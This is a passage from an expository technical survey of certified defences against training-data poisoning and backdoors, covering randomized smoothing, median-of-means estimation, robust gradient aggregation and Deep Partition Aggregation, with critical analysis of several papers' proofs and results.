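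Wang and colleagues' noise covers both kinds of change, but only a very small number of changes. Weber and colleagues expected that RAB and random label flipping would both need substantial extensions before combining them could give useful certified accuracy.

### Training and prediction

To train the ensemble, the defender repeats these steps N times. They draw Gaussian noise for each training image, add it, and train a model on the noisy images. They then hash the trained model's file, producing a fixed string of digits that depends on every byte of the file, and use this string to seed a random number generator. The generator produces one more noise image, which the defender stores with the model.

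To classify a test input, the defender adds each model's stored noise image to the input, runs the model on the sum and counts the votes. They use the counts to calculate confidence bounds for pA and pB, and then the radius. They return the label if the radius is at least as large as the trigger they want to cover, and abstain otherwise. The defender has to supply the assumed strength of the trigger and the number r of poisoned images.

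The stored noise is added to test images because the models have seen only noisy images in training and do badly on clean ones. Weber and colleagues argue that adding fresh random noise to the test input would weaken the bound. The hash makes the noise a fixed function of the trained model, so adding it is part of how that model classifies an image, and the theorem applies unchanged. At small radii on ImageNette, a collection of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, this step raised certified accuracy from around 20% to around 80%.

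The defender doesn't need to train or sample for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a test input by a vote among the K closest training examples. When Gaussian noise is added to a training example, its squared distance from the test input follows a known distribution, the non-central chi-squared. Weber and colleagues divide the possible distances into L bands, calculate the probability that each example lands in each band, and add up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which a given label wins. For n examples and C classes, the number of steps grows as K^(2+C)·n²·L·C, though a faster version for K = 1 takes a number of steps proportional to n. The method gives exact vote shares, so the limit of 2.46σ that comes from sampling 1,000 models no longer applies.

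### What RAB certified

In the early 2020s, Weber and colleagues tested RAB on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They used 1,000 models for the first two and 200 for ImageNette, with σ = 0.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on the others. They started each model from pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small dataset that contained the poison. That dataset was 0.1% of MNIST (60 images) or CIFAR-10 (50 images), or 1% of ImageNette. The certificates cover changes to those images, on the assumption that the pre-trained weights are clean.

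The triggers were a single pixel, a group of four pixels and a fixed noise pattern blended over the whole image. All three had an L2 norm of 0.1, so the single pixel changed by a tenth of its range. The table gives accuracy on triggered test images, with ranges across the three triggers. Weber and colleagues counted only images on which the attack had fooled an ordinary model, so an undefended model scores 0%.

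| Dataset | RAB, certified | RAB, measured | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23–24% | 40–41% | 57–64% | 3% | 2–3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24–25% | 43% | 27–31% | 28–31% | 15–17% |
| ImageNette | 9–16% | 30–39% | 45–54% | 18–53% | 30–42% |

The last three columns show empirical defences that search the training data for outliers and remove them. Activation Clustering groups the training images by their values in the network's last hidden layer, and Spectral Signatures looks for unusual directions in those internal values. Sphere is an outlier filter from Steinhardt and colleagues. None of the three comes with a certificate here. RAB's measured accuracy was the highest on CIFAR-10, but Activation Clustering beat it on MNIST and ImageNette. RAB's ordinary accuracy was close to that of undefended models, losing 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on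 MNIST and roughly one to four on the other two datasets.

These percentages describe a set of hard inputs, which may also be small. For a further experiment with differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, the paper reports that triggers of the same strength succeeded 0.2% of the time on MNIST, 13% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 2% to 3% on ImageNet photographs. The private training was meant to make the models more stable, but it did not significantly improve certified accuracy.

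It is also unclear how many poisoned images the certified percentages allow for. Weber and colleagues' prediction algorithm divides the radius by √r, but their definition of certified accuracy refers to the formula without that factor and compares it with the norm of a single trigger. Under that definition, the certificates cover one poisoned image.

On a spam dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features each, the exact nearest-neighbour method certified 33% to 42% of the triggered inputs that had fooled the ordinary classifier. On images, it certified less than 2%, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognize pictures.

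### Noise fitted to each image

RAB gives every image the same amount of noise. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cert-SSBD*, argue that this wastes some of the possible radius. Images far from the boundary between two classes could take more noise, and images near it need less. Their method adjusts σ separately for each image by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search for the value that gives the largest radius. It then trains an ensemble in the same way as RAB. At prediction time it also picks a σ for the test input, written σₓ, and reports the radius

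(σₓ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This formula doesn't follow from the training procedure. If training image i has noise of size σᵢ, the Gaussian calculation gives

√(‖δ₁‖²/σ₁² + … + ‖δₙ‖²/σₙ²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

An attacker can put the whole change into the images with the least noise, so a safe radius has to use the smallest σᵢ in the training set. Qiao and colleagues' theorem instead assumes that every training image has noise of size σₓ. But the defender chooses σₓ for the test input after training, and raising it adds no noise to any training image. In one of their examples, the search raises σₓ from 0.25 to 0.311, which, with the same votes, would enlarge the reported radius by 24% without any change to the training data or the models. The search also sets the training noise using the poisoned images, so the noise depends on the attack, but the proof assumes it is fixed.

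The defender also compares each new test input with earlier ones. If two inputs have different labels and their certified regions overlap, the defender shrinks the newer region or gives the newer input the older label. No such overlap occurred in the experiments. This comparison doesn't fix the formula, because the regions consist of possible test images and the theorem concerns changes to the training set.

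This caveat applies to the reported gains over RAB. On triggered ImageNette images at a radius of 0.75, certified accuracy rose from RAB's 20% to 27% for the single-pixel trigger and from 19% to 34% for the blended one. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, it fell from 8% to 4% for the single-pixel trigger and from 9% to 1% for the blended one.

The MNIST results have another problem. The percentages are consistent with a test on only the digits 0 and 1, for which MNIST has 980 and 1,135 test images. The attacker's target was 0, and a model that predicted 0 for every triggered image would be right on 980 of 2,115, or 46.34%. Both methods scored exactly this at radius 0 against the blended trigger. It looks as though the backdoor worked on almost every 1, and the certified images were 0s, whose correct label was the attacker's target. When the attacker instead gave each class its own wrong label,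 RAB's score dropped below 1%, while Cert-SSBD again scored 46%.

Qiao and colleagues also designed an attack for an opponent who knows their defence. It poisons the training images most similar to vulnerable test images. Under this attack, certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0 rose from 46% to between 90% and 94%. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the new attack was weaker than the old one.

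### Removing the noise before training

Another way to improve smoothing is to clean the noisy images before training on them. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. The defender adds Gaussian noise to every training image, removes it with a ready-made diffusion model, and trains a classifier on the result. After many repetitions, the classifiers' votes give a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(pA) for the total L2 change to the training set.

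The formula doesn't change, because denoising is one more step that acts on the noisy data. Denoising, training and prediction together form a new function h, and the theorem holds for h too. The defender does have to trust the diffusion model. If the attacker could also tamper with the diffusion model's training images, those changes would bypass the noise.

The guarantee covers changes to training pixels but, like RAB's, leaves any altered labels in place. Hong and colleagues claim it only for clean test inputs, so it gives promise (a) for clean-label attacks. They say the certificate doesn't hold for backdoors because the trigger changes the test input. But a certificate computed for the triggered image itself would still give promise (b), as it does for Levine and Feizi's method.

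Hong and colleagues certified predictions by training 10,000 CIFAR-10 models on differently denoised copies of the training set. The models' ordinary accuracy ranged from 58% to 92%, depending on σ. The certificates cover the full training set of 50,000 images, compared with 50 fine-tuning images for RAB.

They then ran seven published clean-label attacks 100 times each. These tests used far fewer models than a certificate needs, so the results are empirical and guarantee nothing about other attacks. Bullseye Polytope distorts a few training images so that a network's internal features for them surround those of the target. Against fine-tuned models, it succeeded every time without the defence and never at σ = 0.1, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. The defence reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew, which works on models trained from scratch, from 65% to 9%, but accuracy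 also dropped from 92.3% to 86.5%. Raising σ to 0.25 reduced the attack's success rate to 3% and accuracy to 72%.

Light denoising sometimes failed to stop attacks. When the attacker's changes were limited by their L2 norm instead of by the largest change to any pixel, the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, rose from 40.5% to 66.5% at σ = 0.1 and fell to 19.5% only at σ = 0.25. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time at σ = 0.1. An uncertified defence that trains on carefully chosen noise did about as well as denoising against Witches' Brew, with 87.6% accuracy and an 8% attack success rate.

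Hong and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by training for a few rounds on the original, possibly poisoned images before training on the denoised ones. This invalidates the guarantee, contrary to what they state, because the model learns from the attacker's images without any noise. Starting from a model trained on separate, trusted data avoids the problem.

The certificates also fall far short of the attacks that the defence stopped in practice. The attacker could alter 500 CIFAR-10 images, each by an L2 norm of up to 3.48, so the total change could reach √500 × 3.48, or about 78. With 10,000 unanimous models and an error rate of 0.001, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.2σ, which is 6.4 at σ = 2, the strongest noise Hong and colleagues used. They found that attacks failed even at sizes for which they could certify nothing. They suggest that either the known attacks are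 much weaker than the worst case or a more careful proof could certify more.

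## What is median-of-means, and how much corruption does it withstand?

Median-of-means estimates the mean of a list of numbers by splitting them into blocks, averaging each block and taking the median of the averages. It tolerates arbitrary changes to a limited number of data points. Adding Gaussian noise to the training data, by contrast, certifies only against a limited total change to the pixels, and an attacker can exceed that limit by changing a few images drastically. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020) credits median-of-means to Nemirovsky and Yudin (1983) and, independently, to Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986). The method does not involve neural networks, but the certificates obtained by splitting training data use the same counting argument.

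### Twelve waiting times

Suppose a clinic records twelve waiting times in minutes and divides them into three blocks:

- 4, 7, 9, 20 (average 10)
- 5, 6, 8, 17 (average 9)
- 3, 7, 10, 24 (average 11)

The mean of all twelve waits is 10, and so is the median of the three block averages. The plain median is only 7.5, because most waits are short and a few long ones pull the mean up. Suppose somebody changes the 8 to 8,000, and then the 24 to 8,000 as well.

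| Estimate | Original data | 8 changed to 8,000 | 24 changed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 676 | 1,341 |
| Median | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Median-of-means | 10 | 11 | 2,005 |

One bad value is enough to ruin the mean. It also raises the second block's average to 2,007, but median-of-means still gives 11, the median of 10, 2,007 and 11. With three blocks, two bad values in different blocks are enough to ruin median-of-means. The plain median withstands both, but it is not a good estimate of the mean even without corruption.

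The estimate also depends on how the values are grouped. If the clinic had put the four shortest waits in one block and the four longest in another, median-of-means would have given 7.75 on the original data. The blocks should therefore be random, or at least chosen without looking at the values.

### Why the median of the averages is accurate

Suppose the n numbers are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where σ describes the data rather than any added noise. Each of the k blocks holds b = n/k numbers, so its average has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√b. By Chebyshev's inequality, any random quantity with finite variance lands more than t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². With t = 2, each block average misses μ by more than 2σ/√b with probability at most 1/4.

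The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the block averages do. At most a quarter of them should, on average, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a count of independent events strays so far above its expected value:

P(at least k/2 blocks miss) ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − 1/4)²) = exp(−k/8).

Substituting b = n/k, the error of median-of-means is at most

2σ√(k/n) with probability at least 1 − exp(−k/8).

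Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) give this proof in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* and compare the result with the ordinary mean. If the defender knows only that the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality is essentially the best available guarantee for the mean. At a failure probability of 0.1%, the error bound is 31.6σ/√n for the mean and 15.1σ/√n for median-of-means with 57 blocks. At one in a million, the bound is 1,000σ/√n for the mean and 21.1σ/√n for median-of-means with 111 blocks. The advantage arises when the data contain rare extreme values. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) points out that for data with Gaussian-like tails, median-of-means needs the same order of sample size as the mean.

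### Counting the spoiled blocks

Suppose an attacker sees all n numbers and replaces m of them. Each number belongs to one block, so at most m of the block averages change. If k > 2m, more than half of the averages are unchanged, so the median lies between the smallest and largest of the unchanged averages. This step requires no assumption about where the data came from.

If k < 2m, the attacker can corrupt more than half the blocks with one enormous value each and move the estimate as far as they like. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) puts the breakdown point at k/(2n) or higher, since outliers that share a block do less damage. An attacker who knows the blocks will spread the outliers out, so with 57 blocks and 10,000 numbers, corrupting 29 numbers, or 0.29% of the data, is enough. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives the breakdown point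 of the mean as 1/(n + 1) and that of the plain median as 1/2.

An estimate that the attacker can't move arbitrarily far may still be poor. When k is barely above 2m, a single unlucky clean block can end up as the median. To get a useful error bound, the defender needs some margin, for example k = 4m. The attacker then spoils at most a quarter of the blocks, and the median is accurate as long as fewer than another quarter miss μ by chance. With t = √8, Chebyshev's inequality gives each original average a probability of at most 1/8 of missing by more than √8·σ/√b. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a quarter of them miss is at most exp(−2k(1/4 − 1/8)²) = exp(−k/32). Otherwise the error is at most

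√8·σ√(k/n) = √8·σ√(4m/n) ≈ 5.7σ√α,

where α = m/n is the corruption ratio. The bound holds even though the attacker sees the data first, because it counts the blocks that missed before the attack and then adds the m that the attacker can spoil.

If 100 of 10,000 numbers are corrupt, the defender uses 400 blocks of 25 and gets an error of at most 0.57σ, except with a probability of about four in a million. If 10,000 of a million numbers are corrupt, the blocks still hold 25 numbers each and the bound is still 0.57σ. More data doesn't help when the corrupted share stays the same. Laforgue and colleagues explain that median-of-means has the accuracy of one clean block rather than the full dataset, and that the block can't grow if the number of outliers grows in proportion to n.

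The rule k > 2m also means b < 1/(2α). Blocks must hold fewer than 50 numbers at 1% corruption and fewer than 5 at 10%. From 25% upwards they can hold only one number each, which turns median-of-means into the plain median. Laforgue and colleagues' bounds cover corruption rates up to 50%, but their constants go to infinity as the rate approaches 50%.

In practice the defender doesn't know m and has to assume an upper limit. Setting it too high makes the blocks smaller than necessary, which reduces accuracy, but setting it too low can let the attacker corrupt a majority of the blocks.

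### When the square-root rate is the best possible

An error proportional to √α falls slowly, since halving it requires cutting the corruption to a quarter. If the defender knows only that the variance is finite, no estimator can achieve a better rate. For example, a distribution may put 1% of its values about ten standard deviations above the rest, which raises its mean by about 0.1σ. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can replace all of these large values with ordinary ones. The result looks like a sample from a distribution that never had the large values, so no estimator can determine which of the two means is right.

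*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) determines whether median-of-means achieves the best rate under this kind of attack for several classes of data. The question had previously been open outside the Gaussian case. The paper assumes that the clean numbers are independent draws from one distribution and that the attacker inspects them before replacing a share α. The table gives the part of the error that remains no matter how much data there is, omitting constant factors.

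| Assumption about the clean data | Number of blocks | Remaining error | Best possible rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | 2 to 2.5 times αn | σ√α | Yes |
| Infinite variance, finite moment of order 1 + r, with r between 0 and 1 | 2 to 2.5 times αn | proportional to α^(r/(1+r)) | Yes |
| Tails that shrink at least as fast as an exponential distribution's | proportional to α^(2/3)·n | σα^(2/3) | No |
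| Symmetric, with enough values near the centre | a fixed share of n | σα | Yes |

The first two results hold for corruption ratios up to 40%. For data with infinite variance, the other estimator known to reach the best rate is Catoni's M-estimator, which reduces the weight of extreme values. It tolerates 26% corruption at r = 0.5 and 16% at r = 0.1, whereas the limit for median-of-means stays at 40%. But this higher tolerance comes with a constant of at least 135 in the error bound. At 1% corruption, the finite-variance theorem therefore guarantees only an error below roughly 13.5σ, plus a term that shrinks with n. The simpler calculation with k = 4m gives 0.57σ at 1%, but it can't go beyond 25% corruption. De Juan and Mazuelas studied the rates and did not try to reduce the constants.

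The third row is the negative result. Block averages of skewed data are themselves slightly skewed, so their median differs from their mean by an amount on the order of σ/b. The attacker can shift the median past a share m/k = αb of the block averages, which moves it by about αb·σ/√b = ασ√b. Larger blocks reduce the skew but give the attacker more influence. The two errors are equal at b = α^(−2/3), where each is σα^(2/3). De Juan and Mazuelas prove that no choice of k can improve on this rate for every distribution in the class. The trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, reaches a rate of α log(1/α).

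For symmetric data there is no skew to reduce, so small blocks are best and the error falls to σα. Symmetric distributions include Gaussians and Student's t distributions with finite variance, which can have heavy tails. The theorem requires α to be below a threshold that is at most one sixth and often much lower.

The defender has to decide in advance which row of the table applies. At a corruption ratio of 0.1%, blocks of about 400 suit the finite-variance case and leave an error of about 0.03σ, again ignoring constants. If the tails are light, blocks of 100 would leave 0.01σ, and symmetry could bring the error down to 0.001σ. Choosing blocks of 400 leaves the larger error even on Gaussian data, because de Juan and Mazuelas construct an attack that, at this block size, causes an error of order σ√α for every distribution with a finite third moment. The trimmed mean doesn't need to be adjusted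 to the distribution in this way.

### One third outliers

Goldwasser and colleagues needed an estimator that tolerates more corruption than this, and they give an example in which median-of-means fails. Two thirds of the draws are −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the true centre is 0. The other third all equal some large number c.

About a third of the values are −1, a third are 1 and a third are the outlier c, so a block of b random draws contains no outlier with probability (2/3)^b. This is 4/9 for b = 2 and smaller for larger blocks, so with enough data most blocks of two or more numbers contain at least one c. If c is 1,000 and b = 2, the average of each such block is at least 499.5, and so is the median of the averages. Blocks of one number avoid this, but they reduce the estimator to the plain median, which is 1 however large the sample.

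At 1% corruption, the same calculation allows much larger blocks. A block of up to 68 random draws is more likely than not to be clean, whereas the limit on block size is 49 when an attacker places one outlier in each block.

Part of the failure would affect any estimator that relies on the data alone. The same data would arise if the genuine values were half 1s and half cs and the −1s were the outliers, so identifying 0 as the centre requires further knowledge, such as how widely the genuine values spread.

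### Averaging the medians instead

Goldwasser and colleagues' alternative reverses the two steps. It splits n numbers into about √n batches of about √n each, takes the median of every batch and averages these medians. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) had already analysed this mean-of-medians for symmetric noise with tails so heavy that it may have no mean. Goldwasser and colleagues extended the analysis to arbitrary outliers under three conditions:

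- The genuine values have mean μ and lie within a distance B of it, except with a small probability β.
- At least two thirds of all draws are genuine and within that distance, or (1 − α)(1 − β) ≥ 2/3.
- The distribution of all the data, *outliers included*, is symmetric about μ.

The second condition makes it very likely that most values in a batch lie within B of μ, and then the batch's median does too. The third makes a median that is too high exactly as likely as one that is equally far too low, so the errors cancel in the average. For large enough n, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most

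4 exp(−γ√n), with γ = min(1/100, 2ε²/B²).

This bound doesn't depend on how large the outliers are. But its exponent grows only with √n, and γ is at most 1/100, so bringing the failure probability down to 0.1% takes about 690,000 numbers.

The example with one third outliers does not meet the third condition because every outlier lies on the same side, and mean-of-medians also fails on it. In a large batch the median is almost always 1, so the average of the medians is close to 1 too. If half of the outliers were at −c instead, the batch medians would be −1 and 1 equally often, and their average would approach 0. The ordinary mean would also approach 0, but with an error proportional to c. Mean-of-medians therefore suits noise that the defender has reason to believe is balanced, but not an attacker who can place the outliers freely and will put them all on one side.

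### Why many dimensions are harder

Neural networks learn by repeatedly averaging gradients to adjust their parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Each gradient is a vector that describes how one training example would change the parameters. It has one coordinate per parameter, often millions or billions in total. A natural way to protect training would be to replace every average with a robust one.

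Applying median-of-means to each coordinate separately leaves an error of order σ√α in every one of them. The same corrupted vectors can be off in all d coordinates at once, and the errors combine to an L2 norm of

√(d·σ²α) = σ√(αd).

With 1% corruption and a million parameters, the error is 0.1σ per coordinate but 100σ in total, ignoring constants. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) proves more generally that applying a rule that is robust for single numbers coordinate by coordinate adds a factor of √d to the error. The best possible error has no such factor. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, give it as proportional to √α times the standard deviation in the direction where the clean vectors vary most.

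Corrupted vectors are also hard to spot in high dimensions. With Gaussian data, a typical clean vector lies about σ√d from the mean, because deviations of about σ in each coordinate add up. The attacker can place all the corrupted vectors at that same distance in one diagonal direction. None of them is then unusually far from the mean or has an unusual value in any coordinate, but together they shift the mean by ασ√d, which is 10σ in the example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes how coordinate-by-coordinate estimators miss corruption hidden in such a direction.

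To find it, the defender has to look in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. The Tukey median, proposed in 1975, is a point that lies as near the middle as possible whichever direction the data are viewed from. It has the best possible error, but known methods for computing it take time exponential in d. According to *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), practitioners had to choose between a large error and exponential time until about 2016, when two papers introduced efficient methods. A common approach, called filtering, finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, removes or down-weights those far out along it, and repeats. For Gaussian data, the early guarantees need on the order of d/α² vectors, which is ten billion for a million parameters and 1% corruption.

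Computation was another obstacle, because finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes time proportional to d³. Practical implementations therefore cut the vectors into short chunks and filtered each one separately. In 2023, Choudhary and colleagues exploited this chunking with an attack that stays near the permitted error in every chunk, which brings back the factor of √d. By corrupting 20% of the gradients, they reduced the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10%.

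*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for chunks. Its method estimates the direction with a randomized procedure, in time roughly proportional to the size of the data, and keeps an error bound that doesn't grow with d. With more than 8,000 coordinates, it ran over 300 times faster than earlier filtering. It stopped all ten attacks tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The proof requires a corruption ratio below 1/12, though the method still worked at 20% in experiments.

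Even this bound limits the error in only one averaging step. Training takes many steps, so the bound does not certify a prediction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might move each step only slightly and still achieve its goal by the end of training.

### Aggregating one prediction

A defender who cares about the answer to one test input can avoid the factor of √d by training a separate model on each block, giving all the models the same input and combining their outputs rather than their parameters. Each output is a single number, so d = 1 even if each model has a billion parameters. Combining the parameters of separately trained networks would make little sense anyway, since two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order.

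Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, do this for models that predict a number. Suppose 101 models, each trained on its own block of past records, estimate how long a patient will wait, and 80 of them answer 15 minutes or less. The median stays at 15 or below as long as at least 51 models still give such an answer. The attacker can therefore change any 29 of the models without pushing the median above 15. In general, if T models vote (with T odd) and V of them are at or below the threshold, the prediction tolerates

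R = V − (T + 1)/2

changed models. As long as inserting or deleting a training example affects only one block, the certificate covers R insertions or deletions in total.

This argument also counts spoiled blocks, but it omits the step that used Chebyshev's inequality. It needs no assumption about the data or the type of model, and the attacker may change the affected models in any way. As with any certificate, the prediction may still be wrong. In 2022 experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when 1% of the training set was corrupt, and up to 30% when 4% was.

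The same method applies to binary classification. If an odd number of models each output 0 or 1, the median of their outputs is the majority vote.

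## How does partition aggregation turn block voting into a certificate for neural networks?

In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, the defender splits the training data into k parts, trains one neural network on each part and has the networks vote on each test input. A training example influences only the network trained on its part, so an attacker who inserts ten examples can change at most ten votes. If the winning class leads by enough, ten votes can't overturn the result. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes splitting and voting as the most effective way to get guarantees against poisoning for images.

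### The algorithm and its certificate

The defender chooses k and a hash function h, a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values. The defender then takes these steps:

1. Divide h(t) by k for every training example t, and put t in the part numbered by the remainder.
2. Train one base classifier on each part, with no access to the other parts.
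3. Run all k base classifiers on the test input and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for another class c′. The certified radius is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c]))/2⌋.

The maximum is over all other classes, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise. The radius is measured by symmetric difference, so it counts insertions and deletions.

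Suppose 40 networks vote on whether an image shows a 1 or a 7, and ties go to 1. If 1 wins by 30 votes to 10, the radius is (30 − 10)/2 = 10, because ten networks can switch sides and leave a 20–20 tie, which still goes to 1. If 7 wins by 30 votes to 10, the formula adds one vote to the rival's count to account for the tie rule, giving (30 − 11)/2 = 9.5, which rounds down to 9. Nine switches leave 7 ahead by 21 to 19, but a tenth produces a tie that 7 loses.

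The proof is short. Let D be the clean training set and D′ a poisoned one that differs from it by at most ρ insertions and deletions. Every inserted or deleted example has one hash value and so belongs to one part, which means that at most ρ parts differ between D and D′. Wherever the parts are identical, so are the trained networks and their votes. At most ρ votes therefore change. The winner loses at most ρ votes and any rival gains at most ρ, so

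n_c(D′) − n_c′(D′) ≥ n_c(D) − n_c′(D) − 2ρ ≥ 1[c′ < c].

Rearranging the definition of ρ gives the last inequality, which means that c still beats c′, or at least ties with it if c wins ties. The factor of 2 appears because each network that switches from c to c′ narrows the gap by two votes.

The argument for DPA involves no randomness, and the defender counts the votes of all k networks. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, usually has to estimate vote shares from a sample, which limits the radius and leaves a small chance of a false certificate.

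The proof also holds if the attacker knows the hash function. An attacker who knows that the hash is a sum of pixel values can adjust a few pixels of a poisoned image to send it to any part. The certificate already covers the most damaging plan, which is to send each poisoned image to a different part.

### What a radius covers

Altering an image counts as a deletion and an insertion. Painting the white square on a 7 raises the sum of its pixels, which usually moves the image to a different part and so changes two networks. A radius of 10 therefore covers ten inserted images or five altered ones. It also covers ten flipped labels, although the symmetric difference counts each flip as 2. The pixel sum ignores the label, so a relabelled image stays in its part and changes only one network.

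The backdoor in the digit example alters 100 images and has size 200. To certify a 7 against it, the defender needs at least 401 parts, and with exactly 401, all the networks must agree. With 1,001 parts of about 13 images each, 701 networks must answer 7. That is demanding, but smoothing would have needed noise more than eight times the full range from black to white. The backdoor fails here because at most 100 of the 1,001 networks have a stamped image in their training data, at most another 100 have lost a genuine 7, and the rest train on exactly the data they would have had without the attack.

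The certificate assumes that changing a single example in a network's training data can make that network give any answer, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the unit-cost assumption. A network trained on 1,000 images will often give the same answer after one of them changes, so the true radius may be much larger than ρ.

### Keeping the parts separate

The step from "at most ρ examples changed" to "at most ρ parts changed" works only if each example's part depends only on the example itself. Suppose the defender dealt out the training images in turn, the first to part 1, the second to part 2, and so on. An attacker who inserted one image at the top of the list would shift every later image into the next part, so all the parts would change and the certificate would no longer hold. Sorting the images first doesn't help, because an inserted image still shifts everything after it. Assigning each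 image by its hash avoids this, because the image's part then doesn't depend on the other images or on the order or size of the dataset.

Hashing produces parts of unequal size. Levine and Feizi point out that a network usually loses more accuracy from ten missing images than it gains from ten extra ones, so uneven parts slightly lower the average accuracy.

Identical parts are guaranteed to produce identical votes only if training is deterministic. Neural network training normally starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two networks trained on the same part might disagree about a difficult 7, and votes could change without any attack. Levine and Feizi remove this randomness by sorting the images within each part before training and fixing the seed of the random number generator. Sorting is safe at this stage because an inserted image affects only the part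 it belongs to.

Each network is trained with its own seed, which is the number of its part. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, accuracy was 95.9% with separate seeds and 95.3% with one seed for all the networks. One possible reason is that the seed also controls how the training procedure randomly crops the images. If every network sees the same crops, the networks tend to make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

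The separation is easy to break by accident. The training code that Levine and Feizi started from rescaled every image using the average and spread of pixel values in the whole training set, even when it trained on a small subset. One inserted image would have changed those constants slightly for every network, so no network trained on D would have been certain to agree with its counterpart trained on D′. They corrected this by computing the constants separately for each part. Tuning the learning rate on the full, possibly poisoned dataset would create the same problem.

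### When one change reaches several parts

The proof doesn't require the training examples to be independent, so Gosch and colleagues were able to extend DPA to graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. In Cora-ML, one of their datasets, the nodes are 2,810 scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the task is to assign each paper to one of seven classes. A graph neural network does this by combining a paper's own features with those of the papers it is linked to.

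Their version divides the data into objects that are known to be clean and objects that the attacker may have changed. The hash may use all of the clean data, plus the one object it is assigning, but no other suspect object. Let d be the largest number of parts that one unit of attack can change, and let ρ be the DPA radius computed from the votes. The prediction is then safe from any attack of size s with

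d·s ≤ ρ.

The proof is the same as before, except that s altered objects can change up to d·s votes instead of s. If the result holds for up to ρ = 10 changed votes and each altered object can reach d = 3 parts, the certificate covers three altered objects, which can change at most 9 votes, but not four, which could change 12.

Gosch and colleagues choose a hash that keeps d at 1. They assume that an attacker can change edges and labels but not node features. The hash assigns each edge to a part based on the features of the two nodes it joins, and each label to a part based on the features of its node. Adding or removing an edge therefore changes one part. Rerouting an edge counts as two changes, as altering an image does in DPA.

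If the attacker can also tamper with nodes, one change can affect many more classifiers. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, hash the edges into subgraphs and train a classifier on each. A node with 12 edges may have them in 12 different subgraphs, so altering that node can change 12 classifiers. They therefore measure an attack on a node by its number of edges. With a ρ of 10, the certificate covers two altered nodes with four edges each, but not a single altered node with 12 edges.

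Even this count can miss the effect of changed node features. In their scheme, every subgraph contains all the nodes and their features, and only the edges are divided up. Gosch and colleagues object that a changed feature can then reach every classifier, so the guarantee against altered features applies only to classifying whole graphs, not single nodes. For whole graphs, Li and colleagues remove any node that has no edges left in a subgraph, which keeps its features away from that subgraph's classifier.

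Defenders sometimes make d larger on purpose. *Finite Aggregation*, a later variant of DPA, puts each example into several training sets so that every network has more training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) certifies the result by tracking which networks each part of the data can affect.

Splitting can also badly hurt accuracy when data are scarce, as it does on graphs. When Cora-ML, with 40% of its nodes labelled, is split into 281 parts, each part has four labels on average, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 parts, the ensemble's accuracy was only about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network trained on all the data. Splitting the edges was no better. Beyond about 50 parts, each part had hardly any edges, and the ensemble did worse than a plain network that ignores edges. That network reaches 74%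 accuracy and attacks on the edges cannot affect it, so a certificate against edge poisoning is useful only if certified accuracy exceeds 74%. On every dataset in the comparison, the edge certificates of Li and colleagues gave lower certified accuracy than a network that ignores edges.

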